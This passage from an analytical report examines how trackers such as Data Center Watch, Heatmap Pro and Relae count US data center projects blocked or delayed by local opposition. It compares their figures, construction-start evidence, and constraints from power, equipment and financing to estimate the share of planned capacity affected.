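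The blocked total also depends on one project. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan west of Phoenix in May 2024 after residents objected. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a new project, so the $14 billion still counts as blocked. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan near Richmond, Virginia, and within months proposed a building a third of the size on the same site. Under the group's rules a revived project should move to "delayed", but the group still lists this one as blocked. Without these two projects, the blocked total is $3.3 billion, about 5 percent of the headline number.

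The analysts warn that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple, because utilities, regulation and the market also hold projects up. Headlines tend to omit this warning.

The later totals are harder to check because Data Center Watch sells the project lists behind them. Its *Q2 2025 Update*, priced at $2,500, put that quarter at $98 billion, nearly two thirds of the year's total. The *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives the total for 2025 as $156 billion in one paragraph and $152 billion in another. A project can stay delayed for years, so it could appear in several totals. Adding the $64 billion to the $156 billion would count early 2025 twice. The first report covered only 28 states, so some of the later growth may come from a wider search.

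Some outlets dropped "or delayed", as The Next Web did in *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. The worst exaggeration is probably Perrotta's (2026) headline, *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects in its busiest quarter, and Miklian found only 2,191 data center projects of any status nationwide.

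### Other trackers

Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. So does the quarterly count from Relae, a climate consultancy that was called Carbon Direct until recently.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
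| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Under $130 billion |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Blocked, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $170 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

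The figures $64 billion and $130 billion each appear in more than one row of the table, where they refer to different things. The trackers disagree most clearly about the third quarter of 2026, for which Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations at twice Relae's figure. The gap may come from a few very large projects that only one tracker included.

The trackers differ even more on delays. Over more than two years, Carbon Direct (2026) found 46 projects that opposition had cancelled or delayed. Data Center Watch counted 123 in the 15 months from January 2025 to March 2026. They evidently use different thresholds for counting a project as delayed.

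Relae's breakdown is more useful than its total. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that officials stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. That is less than half a percent of the firm's figure for one quarter, so it almost certainly should be billions.

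Agreement between trackers can be misleading because they reuse one another's counts. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) takes its counts of six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025 from Heatmap. Carbon Direct gives the same two numbers and adds more than 20 for early 2026. That makes more than 51 cancellations, but its own map shows only 46 projects, including stalled ones. All these organizations sell research or advice, some of it to developers worried about opposition, so they have a commercial reason to show that opposition is costly.

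Few trackers report projects' capacity in megawatts. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* cites Heatmap's figure of at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) for the 25 projects cancelled in 2025. That is about 4 percent of the 106 GW that US data centers will need by 2035, according to a forecast the article also cites.

### Which projects broke ground

Miklian counted construction starts instead of announced dollars. Of the 898 projects in his inventory with a known announcement month, 110 were in counties where a local government adopted a restriction in that month or the five months after it. By October 2026, builders had started on 18 of those 110 (16 percent) and on 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

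Most of that 31-point gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those had ten months at most to break ground, while many of the others had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap fell to 7.9 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the restrictions may have made no difference so far, or may have prevented a substantial number of starts.

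A drop of 7.9 percentage points across 110 projects is about nine fewer construction starts, or 2 percent of all starts in the sample. The interval runs from 18 fewer starts to two more.

Only 15 of the restricted projects have a full year of records, which is too few to settle whether restrictions stop construction. Of the 18 restricted projects that started, 15 have no recorded start month. Two of the other three broke ground before they were restricted, so the restrictions could not have prevented those starts.

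Matching projects to restrictions by county probably hides some of the effect, because a project counts as restricted even if only another town in its county adopted the rule. The restriction came from a county government in only 39 of Miklian's 175 pairings of a project with a restriction. The Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, counts as restricted although the city exempted it. Removing that project widens the gap to 8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero.

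Developers or officials cancelled 24 of the 110 restricted projects (22 percent), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9 percent). This difference does not by itself show that restrictions stopped projects, because the restriction came first in only eight of the 24 cases. In six, both happened in the same month, and in ten the cancellation came first. Nine of the cancellation dates are the dates of the reports that mention them, so some of those projects may have been cancelled even earlier.

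A council can pass a restriction after a project has already been cancelled. A developer may give up after a hostile hearing, and the council may then pass a moratorium to prevent the next proposal, which is roughly what happened in Fayetteville, Georgia. The moratorium didn't stop the project in such a case, though residents' opposition may well have. A project can also fail for lack of money or power while the council is still writing its rules.

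Miklian found that restrictions worked less well where residents had organized first, the opposite of what he expected. Builders had started on 17 of the 71 projects in counties where opposition was recorded before the restriction, but on only one of the 39 in counties where it was not. He suggests that residents often organize once a developer has filed for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications is too late. That is plausible and fits Birmingham, Alabama. Poor records could also explain part of the difference, since records for some counties may omit both protests and construction starts.

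### Power, equipment and money

Data centers often open late even without local opposition. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reviewed older requests from large electricity users and found that these users opened about 220 days behind schedule on average. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that 26 percent of 110 data centers due in 2025 ran late, according to Latitude Media. A project listed as delayed by opposition might therefore have been late anyway.

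Sightline counted 140 data center projects worldwide due in 2026, with 16 GW of capacity. In February, only 5 GW was under construction. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that the other 11 GW showed no sign of building work, and that a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the year's planned capacity was unlikely to open by December. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists the causes as limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity.

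By April, Bloomberg headlines were saying that up to half of the US sites planned for 2026 might be delayed or cancelled, according to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026). The headlines probably drew on Sightline's numbers. If so, they applied a worldwide estimate to one country and used the top of its range. Sightline was also estimating what would open by December, and a site that missed that date could still open the following March.

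SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction, published a rebuttal. It agreed that some delays are serious and expected one Oracle site to slip to 2029. But it judged enough other sites to be on time to forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, the same as CoreWeave's own guidance.

The causes of delay are hard to separate because residents also fight the equipment that connects a site to the grid. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the Plaza 500 project won initial county approval in 2024 but still needed a new substation and power lines near homes. Opponents then took their case to the state commission that had to approve the lines. That delay could fairly be listed in a tracker under either opposition or grid connection.

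A shortage of chips or memory tends to affect a later stage, since a building can open on time and then fill slowly with servers. Money seems to be the smallest constraint on the largest companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Moody's raised its forecast of six of these companies' combined capital spending in 2026 to $785 billion, and expected nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Smaller developers need lenders and tenants, and some announce a project before they have either. In Ohio, the queue to connect to AEP's grid shrank by more than four fifths once requests cost money. If announced projects elsewhere are as speculative, some of the data centers that opponents stopped would not have been built anyway.

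### Projects that move

Nobody appears to have followed a large sample of cancelled projects to see whether they were abandoned or moved. Miklian didn't trace relocations, and he writes that telling the two apart needs longer follow-up. The best evidence is Data Center Watch's first list, where $14.5 billion of the $17.8 billion in blocked projects had returned in some form within a year. That share depends almost entirely on Tract, so it is a poor guide to how often blocked projects usually return.

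The count of defeats can also be too high when a developer moves a project to another town. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion plan in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. That summer it was also seeking approval in neighboring Burns Harbor, where it withdrew its petition in October, planning to revise it. The list has a separate entry for each town. The Burns Harbor entry has no disclosed value, but if it had one, the total could have counted roughly the same investment twice.

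Some developers stay and go to court, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that they have won some of these cases. Others wait, as Google did in Luxembourg, where it kept its options on a site for years while the project was suspended.

If a project moves to the next county, the town loses both the project and its demand on the town's water system. The move delays new computing capacity for the country, and it may make little difference to electricity bills for households on the same regional power market.

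### What share of planned capacity

Heatmap compared its figure of $260 billion in cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. This doesn't mean opposition stopped a third of the boom, because developers would have spent the money for a cancelled campus over several years, and the companies' budgets also pay for chips and for buildings abroad.

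The construction that local opposition has stopped is better compared with the US pipeline of planned data centers, which Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts at about $3 trillion, in 3,146 projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030.

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in counties that acted within six months | 110 of 898 | 12% |
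| Announced value cancelled after opposition, January–September 2026 | $260 billion of $3 trillion | 9% |
| The same, if projects with no disclosed value are equally large | $433 billion of $3 trillion | 14% |
| Construction starts missing from restricted counties | 9 of 397 | 2% |

The third row is there because Heatmap found that only about 60 percent of projects disclose a value. The first row assumes that restricted projects are about as large as the others, and the dollar rows assume that Heatmap and Industrial Info Resources value projects the same way.

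On those assumptions, local restrictions and opposition have affected roughly a tenth of planned US capacity. The lasting loss is probably smaller. If half of the cancelled capacity is built elsewhere, which is a guess, the loss would be about 4 to 7 percent. Miklian's estimate of missing starts suggests about 2 percent so far. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also reports rapid growth in new construction.

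Converting the dollars into megawatts widens the range. Two projects on Data Center Watch's first list, one of 50 MW and one of 300 MW, each cost $10 million per megawatt. At that price, $260 billion would build 26 GW. That is 16 percent of the 167 GW that data centers are on pace to need by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). But some announced values include the computers, which cost far more than the building. At $30 million per megawatt, the same money would build about 9 GW, or 5 percent.

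These estimates leave out most of the effect of state pauses. Heatmap doesn't count every project that state action has stalled in Texas. Counting every request in the governor's audit as "stopped" would be worse, since those requests total 200 GW, more than S&P Global's figure for 2030.

They also miss any data center that a developer never proposed because a county had already restricted them. More than half of the counties with restrictions in Miklian's study had no recorded project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes more governments acting before a developer arrives. Some of those places would never have attracted a data center, and others may have turned one away without knowing it. Developers' lists of rejected sites would help separate the two groups, but companies rarely publish them.
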